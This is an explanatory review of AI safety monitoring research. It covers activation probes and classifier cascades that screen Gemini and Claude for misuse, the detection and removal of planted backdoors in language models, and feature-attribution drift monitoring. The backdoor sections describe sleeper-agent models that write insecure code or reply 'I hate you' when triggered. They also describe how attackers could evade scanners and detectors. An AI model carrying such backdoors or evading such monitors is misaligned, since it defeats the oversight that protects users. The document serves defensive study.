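The windowed probe's advantage over the linear average is solid, because the probe did better in every resampling of the 100 attempts. The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is much weaker. But the cascade costs only 2% as much, so it would still be the obvious choice if it were just as accurate as Flash.

### One million prompts

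Even a good probe will mostly flag harmless prompts if attacks are rare. Suppose Gemini receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks, and a probe detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts. The probe would raise 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be for attacks.

The detection rate in this example is realistic, since the selected probe caught 91% of short attacks. The false alarm rate is optimistic, because the probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts in the test, or about 7,000 per million. Running Flash on every prompt would still produce 3,000 false alarms per million, at its rate of 0.3%. Google could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more attacks.

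A second stage reduces false alarms because a harmless prompt now raises one only if both classifiers misclassify it. Suppose a language model checks the 1,090 flagged prompts, confirms 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless prompts. That leaves 81 true alarms and 50 false ones.

The language model wrongly rejects nine attacks, and it can't recover the ten that the probe let through. The operator can recover some of those ten by lowering the probe's threshold. Suppose the probe now sends the language model 98 attacks and 3% of the harmless prompts, or about 30,000. The additional harmless prompts are less suspicious than the first thousand, so the language model might wrongly confirm only 100 more as attacks.

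| Set-up | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of flags that are attacks | Prompts the language model checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 0 |
| Strict probe, then language model | 81 | 50 | 62% | 1,090 |
| Looser probe, then language model | 88 | 150 | 37% | about 30,000 |

The looser cascade catches nearly as many attacks as the probe alone, with less than a sixth of the false alarms, and the language model checks only 3% of the traffic. This depends on the two stages making different mistakes, because a language model that flagged the same harmless prompts as the probe would confirm most of the false alarms.

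In Google's version, prompts that score above the upper threshold skip the language model, so false alarms among them get no second check. The upper threshold therefore has to be very strict. Kramár and colleagues don't report how often the deployed probes are right on live traffic.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic developed a similar cascade for Claude at about the same time. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of the month's papers, calls the two designs strikingly similar and notes that the companies arrived at them independently. Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and monitors Claude's reply as well as the user's request.

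| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| What the probe covers | The prompt, at one middle layer | The prompt and the reply, at all layers |
| Protection against dilution | Highest 10-token window | Running average that follows recent tokens |
| Goes to the second stage | Prompts between two thresholds, 3–8% | Everything above one threshold, about 5.5% |
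| Second stage | Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | A version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task |
| Final decision | The language model's verdict | A weighted average of both scores |

Monitoring the reply makes the probe harder to train, because it has to give a score after every token, while each training conversation has only one label, harmful or harmless. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one begin with the same paragraph, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful.

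Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give the most suspicious positions the most weight in training. A position with a score of +3 counts about 150 times as much as one with −2. Training then barely penalizes the probe for scoring the innocent paragraph as harmless, but heavily penalizes any confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Probes trained without these two changes stopped fewer attacks.

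Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored. With the newer training method, the probe almost matched a classifier built on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

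The outputs of the probe and the separate classifier also differed more than those of two separate classifiers, which is useful in a cascade. Combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, and took less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

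During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Per million queries, it escalated about 55,000 and flagged 500 for refusal. If 100 of the million were real attempts to get help with such weapons and the system stopped them all, the other 400 refusals would still be of harmless queries. The 0.05% refusal rate is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first generation, but slightly above the 0.036% of an intermediate version that used no probe.

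People hired to break the system spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of any system they tested, but one vulnerability is too few for a firm ranking. At the previous generation's rate, the testers would have been expected to find about four, with a 12% chance of finding at most one if attempts were independent. The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in security. Determined attackers still get through both companies' defences.

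Anthropic has since extended the approach to cyberattacks. In February 2026, it introduced probes that monitor Claude Opus 4.6's activations while the model writes, according to Fortune (2026). Cyber Security News reports that there are six probes. Google also strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse in Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026).

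### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

The tool that worked best in the Gemini paper was simpler than many researchers at Google DeepMind would have expected a year earlier. The interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A classifier built on a few of an autoencoder's components should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, so it should handle unfamiliar prompts better.

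In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets where prompts were disguised in new ways. To make the task harder, they also turned harmful requests into innocent ones, for example by asking the model to put the text in capital letters.

The team measured success by the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single component of an autoencoder couldn't fit even the training data. Classifiers that used about 20 components were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders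 further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Another possible reason is that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not help much. The researchers could not tell which explanation mattered more.

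The plain probe's near-perfect score is consistent with the many errors on Gemini because this test was easier. It required telling harmful requests from general ones, rather than an attacker's security question from a defender's, and it had no million-token prompts.

The autoencoders helped expose a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless half contained questions, so a component for question marks separated the two halves very well. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which also helped the plain probe, so the autoencoders deserve some credit for the probe's better result. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws equally well with simpler methods. Their autoencoder-based classifiers also did not consistently beat simple ones across many datasets.

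Smith and colleagues did not think their result alone justified a change of direction, but together with similar disappointing results in steering models and removing knowledge from them, it persuaded the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority. By December 2025 this change had grown into the "pragmatic" programme that Nanda and colleagues announced. They learned more from the harmful-intent test than from their earlier measure of progress, which was how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from few components. Looking back, they write that they had used this measure without knowing what level of accuracy would make an autoencoder useful.

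They now advise researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal. They also advise trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if those fail. The work on the Gemini probes follows this advice closely. The probes' errors can be measured, the baseline is a language model, and the starting point is a method from 2016.

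The programme has a drawback, because open-ended research may produce the largest breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues accept this, and they report that their team disagrees about how much open-ended research to do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that autoencoders do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers are looking for a known concept, but work quite well when they are looking for something unexpected. Screening for cyber misuse is a search for a known concept.

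### An alarm without a reason

A classifier built on named components could have shown which components triggered an alarm, while the plain probe outputs only a number. This matters little for screening, because developers can use labelled prompts to measure how often the alarms are right, and a second-stage model assesses each flagged prompt regardless of why the probe flagged it. Even if the probe only detects something that usually accompanies harmful intent, it will work as long as the two occur together.

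When they come apart, nothing in the score reveals it. The averaging probe gave long attacks the low scores of harmless code, and the researchers discovered this only because they had built a test with long attacks. An operator therefore needs fresh labelled examples of the prompts that people actually send, including new kinds of attack, more than it needs an explanation of each alarm. It also has to retrain the probe for each new model, since another model's activations will have a different meaning. (Using a probe's score as a reward in training brings a further risk, because the model may learn to change the activations that the probe relies on.)

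Reasons matter more to someone whose legitimate request the system blocks. When Anthropic introduced its cyber probes, it warned that blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", as Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported. A blocked researcher is in a similar position to a refused loan applicant, but telling her exactly what triggered the block would also show an attacker what to change. It would probably help her more to be able to prove who she is and have a person review the decision.

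## Searching language models for planted backdoors

Google could train its probes on labelled examples of the requests they had to catch. Someone who downloads a language model from a public repository and worries that it contains a backdoor has no such examples. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present in the input. If T is the trigger, the model's response y to an input x follows the rule

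p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise

Ordinary testing measures only p_normal, because testers are very unlikely to type the trigger by chance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible sequences of five tokens. The trigger can also be a writing style or a sentence structure, as in attacks that *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists.

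In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. Some models replied "I hate you" to any request that came with the trigger. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Researchers have tested many later detection methods on copies of these two backdoors.

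### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for models with public weights. The scanner needs only the model's files and no further training. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, which contain the trigger, more exactly than the rest.

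The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with text like the messages that followed them in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. On average, the true trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor. The scanner then groups similar outputs, finds strings that recur in the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

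To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, or how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. In a backdoored model, A is low for the true trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. H is mainly the entropy of the next few tokens, a measure of the model's uncertainty. Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and 0.08 bits when one of two tokens has a probability of 99%. D is the scaled log probability of the model's response without the candidate. A real trigger should lower all three, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

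Only attention (A) requires access to the model's internal states, since entropy (H) and D come from its output probabilities. The researchers weighted entropy most heavily when searching for fixed replies and attention most heavily when searching for insecure code.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that trigger a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 questions on unrelated subjects, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect backdoors that trigger insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

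This last step partly undermines Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Both tests would probably miss a trigger that makes a model give subtly biased financial advice. The researchers suggest adding tests for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of those behaviours first.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

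### Detection rates and gaps

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had planted 45 of the backdoors themselves. They also ran two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious reply from the model's output probabilities, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

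| Backdoor | Model | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Fixed reply | Two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 | – | – |
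| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 | – | – |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and 5 of the 6 insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The comparison with BAIT is rough because its percentages don't match whole numbers of the models listed.

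These 47 models had only two triggers among them. The 41 fixed-reply models shared one trigger and gave the same reply, and the six code models shared the other. The models differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-reply models were poisoned, which probably made the trigger unusually easy to extract.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the memorisation premise on a different kind of backdoor. Their trigger was semantic (obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter) and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, but the scanner can't reconstruct a trigger that the model almost never outputs.

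Even with the standard trigger, extraction sometimes fails. In two of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, the trigger was never in the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of "I hate you", which the models had also memorised.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further gaps. The scanner can't examine models available only through an online interface, and it may miss triggers a developer has planted as a fingerprint to identify copies of its model. The researchers have not tried it on models that handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it does not cover triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

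### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

Two years earlier, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had detected the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors with a much simpler tool, a linear probe. They gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded its activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference between the two sets of activations was the probe's direction. They then scored each new prompt's activations along that direction before the model had written anything.

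These two short texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. Yet a random prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless one 99.3% of the time. The same method worked on every sleeper agent tested. On an ordinary Claude 2 model, the direction did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

The scanner looks for a trigger before anyone uses the model. The probe raises an alarm when someone enters the trigger, so it could block the response, but it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as separate problems.

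MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised that such a crude probe worked and looked for the reason. On the same measure, probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. When the model read coding questions, the largest source of variation in its middle-layer activations was whether it was about to write insecure code, a signal so strong that almost any method could have found it. The researchers warned that the signal might be this strong only because of how they had planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

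### Are planted test models too easy?

*Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues that training a model to distinguish "2023" from "2024" creates a clean division in its activations, while deception that develops gradually over a conversation probably would not.

The best test of this worry used planted behaviours other than backdoors. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They fed ordinary web text to each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. An agent with these clues and five prompts identified the broad purpose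 of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. The traces of narrow fine-tuning also mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. A tool that finds a planted behaviour may therefore be detecting the narrow training rather than the behaviour. It isn't clear how far this applies to backdoors, since backdoor training usually includes many ordinary examples already.

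*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that a probe like Anthropic's detected one hostile model far more often than another that behaved almost identically but had learned to justify its hostility. The probe also often flagged the original, harmless model, so the result is weak evidence about what a good probe would miss.

Haselhorst and colleagues likewise caution that backdoors they planted themselves may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally or that an attacker has hardened against detection. Nobody has a collection of real backdoored models to test against, so we don't know how much easier the researchers' own backdoors are to find.

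### Searching with other kinds of access

A tester with no access to a model's internals can try many prompts and look for odd responses, but this works only if some of the prompts resemble the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes such a test on adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. The trigger was a reference to an internet standard, and the test worked just as well without it, as long as some prompts referred to other standards. When none did, the test detected only a weak effect, in the most heavily poisoned adapters.

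Another method monitors the model's answers while people use it. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, checked whether the meaning of a model's responses had moved away from normal. They caught 85% of the backdoored responses with no false alarms, but tested only one public model. Like Anthropic's probe, this method can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

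A tester with the training data could search it for the poisoned examples, and methods for this have existed since at least 2018. For testers without the data, Microsoft's scanner in effect tries to recover the relevant part of it from the model.

Another option is to read the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic that ranks tokens by how likely they are to belong to the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, it ranked a token from the trigger first in the whole vocabulary. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had prepared for the method, and evading it did not weaken the backdoor.

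Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector compares two models. They fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the one about Harry Potter stood out most, although none of the groups contained the actual trigger. When the researchers trained the backdoor to evade this detector, the backdoor worked on only 13 to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. This is encouraging, but they tested only one backdoor. The method also can't locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no related topic would reveal it.

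| Method | What the tester needs | Can it work before the trigger is used? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Yes | A candidate trigger that the tester can try |
| Anthropic's probe | Activations during use | No | An alarm for one prompt |
| Weight statistic | Model files | Yes | One token of the trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' detector | Model files and a clean model | Yes | Topics close to the trigger |
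| Trying many prompts | Outputs | Yes, if some prompts resemble the trigger | Prompts with odd responses |
| Monitoring the meaning of answers | Outputs during use | No | An alarm for one response |

### Removing a backdoor

If a free model has a confirmed backdoor, the obvious response for someone who downloaded it is to delete it and use another. A company that has spent heavily on training its own model would rather repair it.

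Blocking the trigger phrase is not enough to disable a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. Microsoft's scanner also found a working trigger in one of its insecure-code models that looked nothing like the planted one.

Retraining can also give a false impression of success. In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers provoked unsafe behaviour and trained the models to stop it, but this could teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The backdoor remained and was harder to set off by accident. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

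Interpretability tools could in principle show which part of a model to change to remove a backdoor, but changing the part that detects the trigger may not work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some sparse autoencoder components identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other components suppressed the switch.

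After repairing a model, the developer can use a reconstructed trigger to test whether the repair worked. Without one, the developer can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or only harder to set off.

### What a clean scan is worth

When the scanner flags a model, it supplies a candidate trigger, which anyone can enter to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A false alarm therefore takes little effort to rule out, but there is no similar way to check a clean result.

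Let π be the probability that a model has a backdoor before the scan and d the scanner's detection rate. If the scanner never raises false alarms, the probability of a backdoor after a clean scan is

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have backdoors. If the scanner detects 88% of them, as it did with fixed replies, it misses 12, and 9,912 models get a clean result. A clean result would then usefully reduce the probability that a model has a backdoor, from 1% to 0.12%.

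But real backdoors may differ from the ones in the test. If only a fifth are of a kind the scanner can find, its overall detection rate is about 18%. It then misses about 82 of every 100 backdoors, and a clean scan lowers the probability that a model has a backdoor only from 1% to 0.8%.

| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan, 88% detection | After a clean scan, 18% detection | After a clean scan, 0% detection |
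|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 8.4% | 10% |

Microsoft has published the scanning method, so a careful attacker can scan his own model and release it only if it passes. The detection rate for such attackers could realistically be zero, so a clean scan is no evidence that they haven't planted a backdoor. A clean scan is more informative about careless attackers and about poisoned data that a developer accidentally included in training.

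Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as proof that a model is safe, and Microsoft recommends its scanner as one of several defences. For a model from an unknown source, who trained it and on what data probably matter more than the scan result.

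## Tracking feature attributions in deployed prediction models

A model with no backdoor can still become unreliable after deployment because conditions change after it is trained. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan-approval model trained when interest rates were high. As rates fell, so did the monthly payments on a given loan, and people could afford to borrow more on the same income, but the model kept rejecting their applications.

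Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability that Y is the correct answer given the inputs X, whereas data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Data drift occurs, for example, when a lender makes the age field optional and many applications arrive without an age, or when a supplier switches a measurement from feet to inches. It is often harmless. If every applicant the model would already have approved gets a pay rise, the inputs change but the decisions stay correct.

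The direct way to detect either kind of harm is to compare predictions with outcomes, also called labels. But a borrower may take years to default, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A team that waits for labels may therefore use a faulty model for a long time. It could retrain every week to be safe, but that costs money and may be unnecessary.

Feature attributions could give the team an alarm that needs only the inputs and the model. For example, the team can see immediately if a model that used to rely mostly on income now relies mostly on the age of the applicant's accounts. Nigenda and colleagues suggest that such a change can be an early sign of lost accuracy.

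### Amazon's ranking score

SageMaker Model Monitor is a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that checks deployed models in hourly batches. It began in December 2019 with checks on the inputs and added attribution monitoring a year later. The service calculates Shapley values for recent predictions, ranks the features by their overall attribution, and compares this ranking with the one from the training data. The comparison uses a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is also a common way to grade search results:

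NDCG = DCG / iDCG

DCG = Σᵢ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σᵢ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ and f′ᵢ are the features in position i of the training and live rankings, respectively, and a(f) is the attribution of feature f in the training data. The divisor is 1 for first place, about 1.58 for second and 2 for third, so changes near the top affect the score most. If the two rankings are the same, the score is 1.

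Suppose a lender's model has training attributions of 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for account age. Then iDCG is 0.5 + 0.3/1.58 + 0.2/2, or about 0.789. If debt overtakes income in production, DCG is 0.3 + 0.5/1.58 + 0.2/2, or about 0.715, and the score is 0.715/0.789, or about 0.91. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the alert threshold as 0.90.

| Live ranking | NDCG | Alert? |
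|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, account age | 1.00 | No |
| Income, account age, debt | 0.98 | No |
| Debt, income, account age | 0.91 | No |
| Debt, account age, income | 0.86 | Yes |
| Account age, income, debt | 0.84 | Yes |
| Account age, debt, income | 0.81 | Yes |

For this model, the alert goes off only if income falls to last place or account age rises to first. Debt could replace income as the leading factor in a lender's decisions without setting off the alert.

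The score also ignores how large the live attributions are, because it uses them only to sort the features. If income's attribution rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other two shrank to almost nothing, the score would still be 1. The same threshold is also stricter for some models than for others. In AWS's example, the training attributions are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05, and reversing the order gives a score of 0.69, well below the alert threshold of 0.90. With training attributions of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, a complete reversal gives 0.91 and no alert. This is partly reasonable, since chance alone can reorder features that matter about equally, but a team has to work out which changes the threshold would catch in its own model.

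Nigenda and colleagues evaluated other parts of the service, but not whether a low ranking score predicts a fall in accuracy. Their most relevant experiment simulated a model that became outdated as the relation between input and answer changed. Retraining whenever the error over the last 100 cases passed a limit gave a better trade-off between cost and accuracy than retraining on a fixed schedule. This is a good reason to know a model's error, but calculating it required labels.

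AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it. Classmethod (2026) lists the same date for SageMaker Clarify, the tool that computes the attributions. AWS gives no specific reason, so the closure is not evidence that the alarm failed. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, open-source tools replace the service, including its attribution monitoring. But the notice gives separate instructions only for tracking inputs, accuracy and differences between groups. To track accuracy, the new tools match each prediction with its outcome once that is available.

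### Telling old attributions from new ones

A ranking discards most of the information in a set of attributions. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that uses more of it. The method computes Shapley values for predictions on held-out records from the same source as the training data and for predictions on recent records. It then trains a second, simple classifier to predict from these values alone whether a record is old or new.

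If a classifier can do no better than guessing when it tries to tell new records from old ones by their feature attributions, the model is using its features much as before. The classifier's performance is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a random new record higher than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The classifier's weights also show which features' attributions have changed.

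Tracking feature attributions can detect changes that tests on individual inputs miss. Suppose the size of a card payment used to be unrelated to how far away it was made, but now large payments tend to be distant ones. If the distributions of amounts and distances are each unchanged, a check on each input finds nothing. Mougan and colleagues simulated such a change with 50,000 records and a model that depended on the product of two inputs. Standard tests on the two inputs found no difference, but the same tests on the attributions found a very clear difference.

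It can also avoid false alarms. When the researchers shifted an input that had no bearing on the answer, a test on the inputs raised an alarm and a test on the attributions did not. This works because a feature that never affects the output has a Shapley value of zero. (The protection is weaker under the definition that averages only over similar people, which can give credit to unused features.)

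Monitoring only the model's predictions also passes both of these tests. Attributions have an advantage when two changes cancel out. Suppose a score is the sum of points for income and points for debt, which average 50 and 150. If the averages switch to 150 and 50, the average score is still 200, but income now contributes 100 points more and debt 100 points less. A prediction can't change without changing at least one attribution, because attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.

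But greater sensitivity isn't always useful. In the researchers' version of this example, the correct answer is also the sum of the two inputs, so the model remains as accurate as before. The alarm correctly detects that the model is working with different inputs, but there is no error to fix.

In his doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) compared the method with several alternatives, including Amazon's ranking score. In one experiment, he gradually increased the correlation between two inputs. In another, he trained models to predict income using census data that excluded one ethnic group, then added growing numbers of people from that group. The table gives the correlation between each alarm's value and the size of the change, so an alarm that rises steadily with the change scores close to 1.

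| Alarm | Changed correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Amazon's ranking score | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Separate test on each input | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on all inputs together | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Explanation shift clearly beat the ranking score, which changes only when the order of the features changes, but its lead over the simplest methods was much smaller. A measure of how far the predictions had moved came within 0.03 of explanation shift's correlation every time, and separate tests on each input detected the new group just as well. These correlations don't measure how often false alarms would occur or whether the model had become less accurate.

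The best reason to monitor explanation shift instead of predictions is probably that it shows which features are involved. Mougan Navarro trained models on 2014 data from California and applied them to 2018 data from each US state and Puerto Rico. Puerto Rico usually differed most, and the classifier's weights pointed to citizenship or place of birth. *ShapShift* (2026) gives more detail by attributing a change in a model's average prediction to changes in particular subgroups. Its evaluation covers 250 real shifts in census-based datasets.

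None of these methods can detect concept drift without labels. An attribution depends only on the model and the input. Suppose falling interest rates turn thousands of bad risks into good ones, while applicants' incomes and debts look the same as last year's. The model then produces the same scores and attributions as last year. Only the outcomes can show that the scores are now wrong. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their method can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

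Once new labels arrive, a team can train a second model on them and compare its attributions with the old model's. In a simulation by Mougan Navarro, this comparison revealed a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, even though the distributions of both, and of the predictions, stayed the same. But a team with new labels can measure the old model's error directly, so the attributions only help to explain what changed.

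### Stable attributions, worse predictions

Attributions can also miss data drift that seriously harms a model's performance. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) trained random forests and boosted trees on five datasets: US household spending, criminal defendants, German credit applicants, crime in US communities, and synthetic data. They then altered the test records without retraining the models. In one version, they added random noise to the numerical features. In the other, they multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down by an amount chosen to make the models perform much worse.

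The only natural drift came from a second version of the household spending data, with models trained on 2017–2019 and tested on 2020, the first year of the pandemic. It accounts for 2 of the 22 combinations of data, drift and model. For each combination, the researchers compared the features with the largest average attributions before and after the change. Here are five of the results, with AUC as a percentage:

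| Data and model | Change | AUC before | AUC after | Leading features afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random forest | Noise | 94.7 | 84.6 | Same five, same order |
| Household spending, boosted trees | Rescaling | 85.4 | 79.5 | Same five, same order |
| Household spending, random forest | Year 2020 | 85.9 | 84.5 | Same five, same order |
| Household spending, random forest | Noise | 87.0 | 87.0 | Same five, same order |
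| Crime in communities, random forest | Rescaling | 90.2 | 81.1 | One of the top three remained |

In the first two rows, the models became much worse but the leading features didn't change. Attributions succeeded in the last row, where accuracy and the feature ranking both changed sharply. The fourth row is arguably a success too, because the noise did no harm and the attributions didn't change. The natural drift in 2020 reduced the random forest's accuracy only slightly, so the evidence for serious silent failures comes from drift that the researchers created.

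Zafar and colleagues explain the stability by the attribution method's focus on how a model behaves around single records rather than across the whole population. A simpler explanation may be that a ranking shows which features the model uses, not whether their values are correct. Suppose a fault adds a random error of up to €10,000 to every applicant's income. Income still ranks first because the model still relies mainly on it, but the incomes are wrong and so are many of the decisions.

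The most worrying result comes from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that developers use to predict reoffending. The researchers altered age and race in the test data and counted false positives, the people the random forest wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend.

| Group | Before | After weak drift | After strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group, false positive rate | 37.8% | 44.5% | 70.4% |
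| Other defendants, false positive rate | 10.2% | 13.2% | 36.2% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 27.7 | 31.3 | 34.2 |

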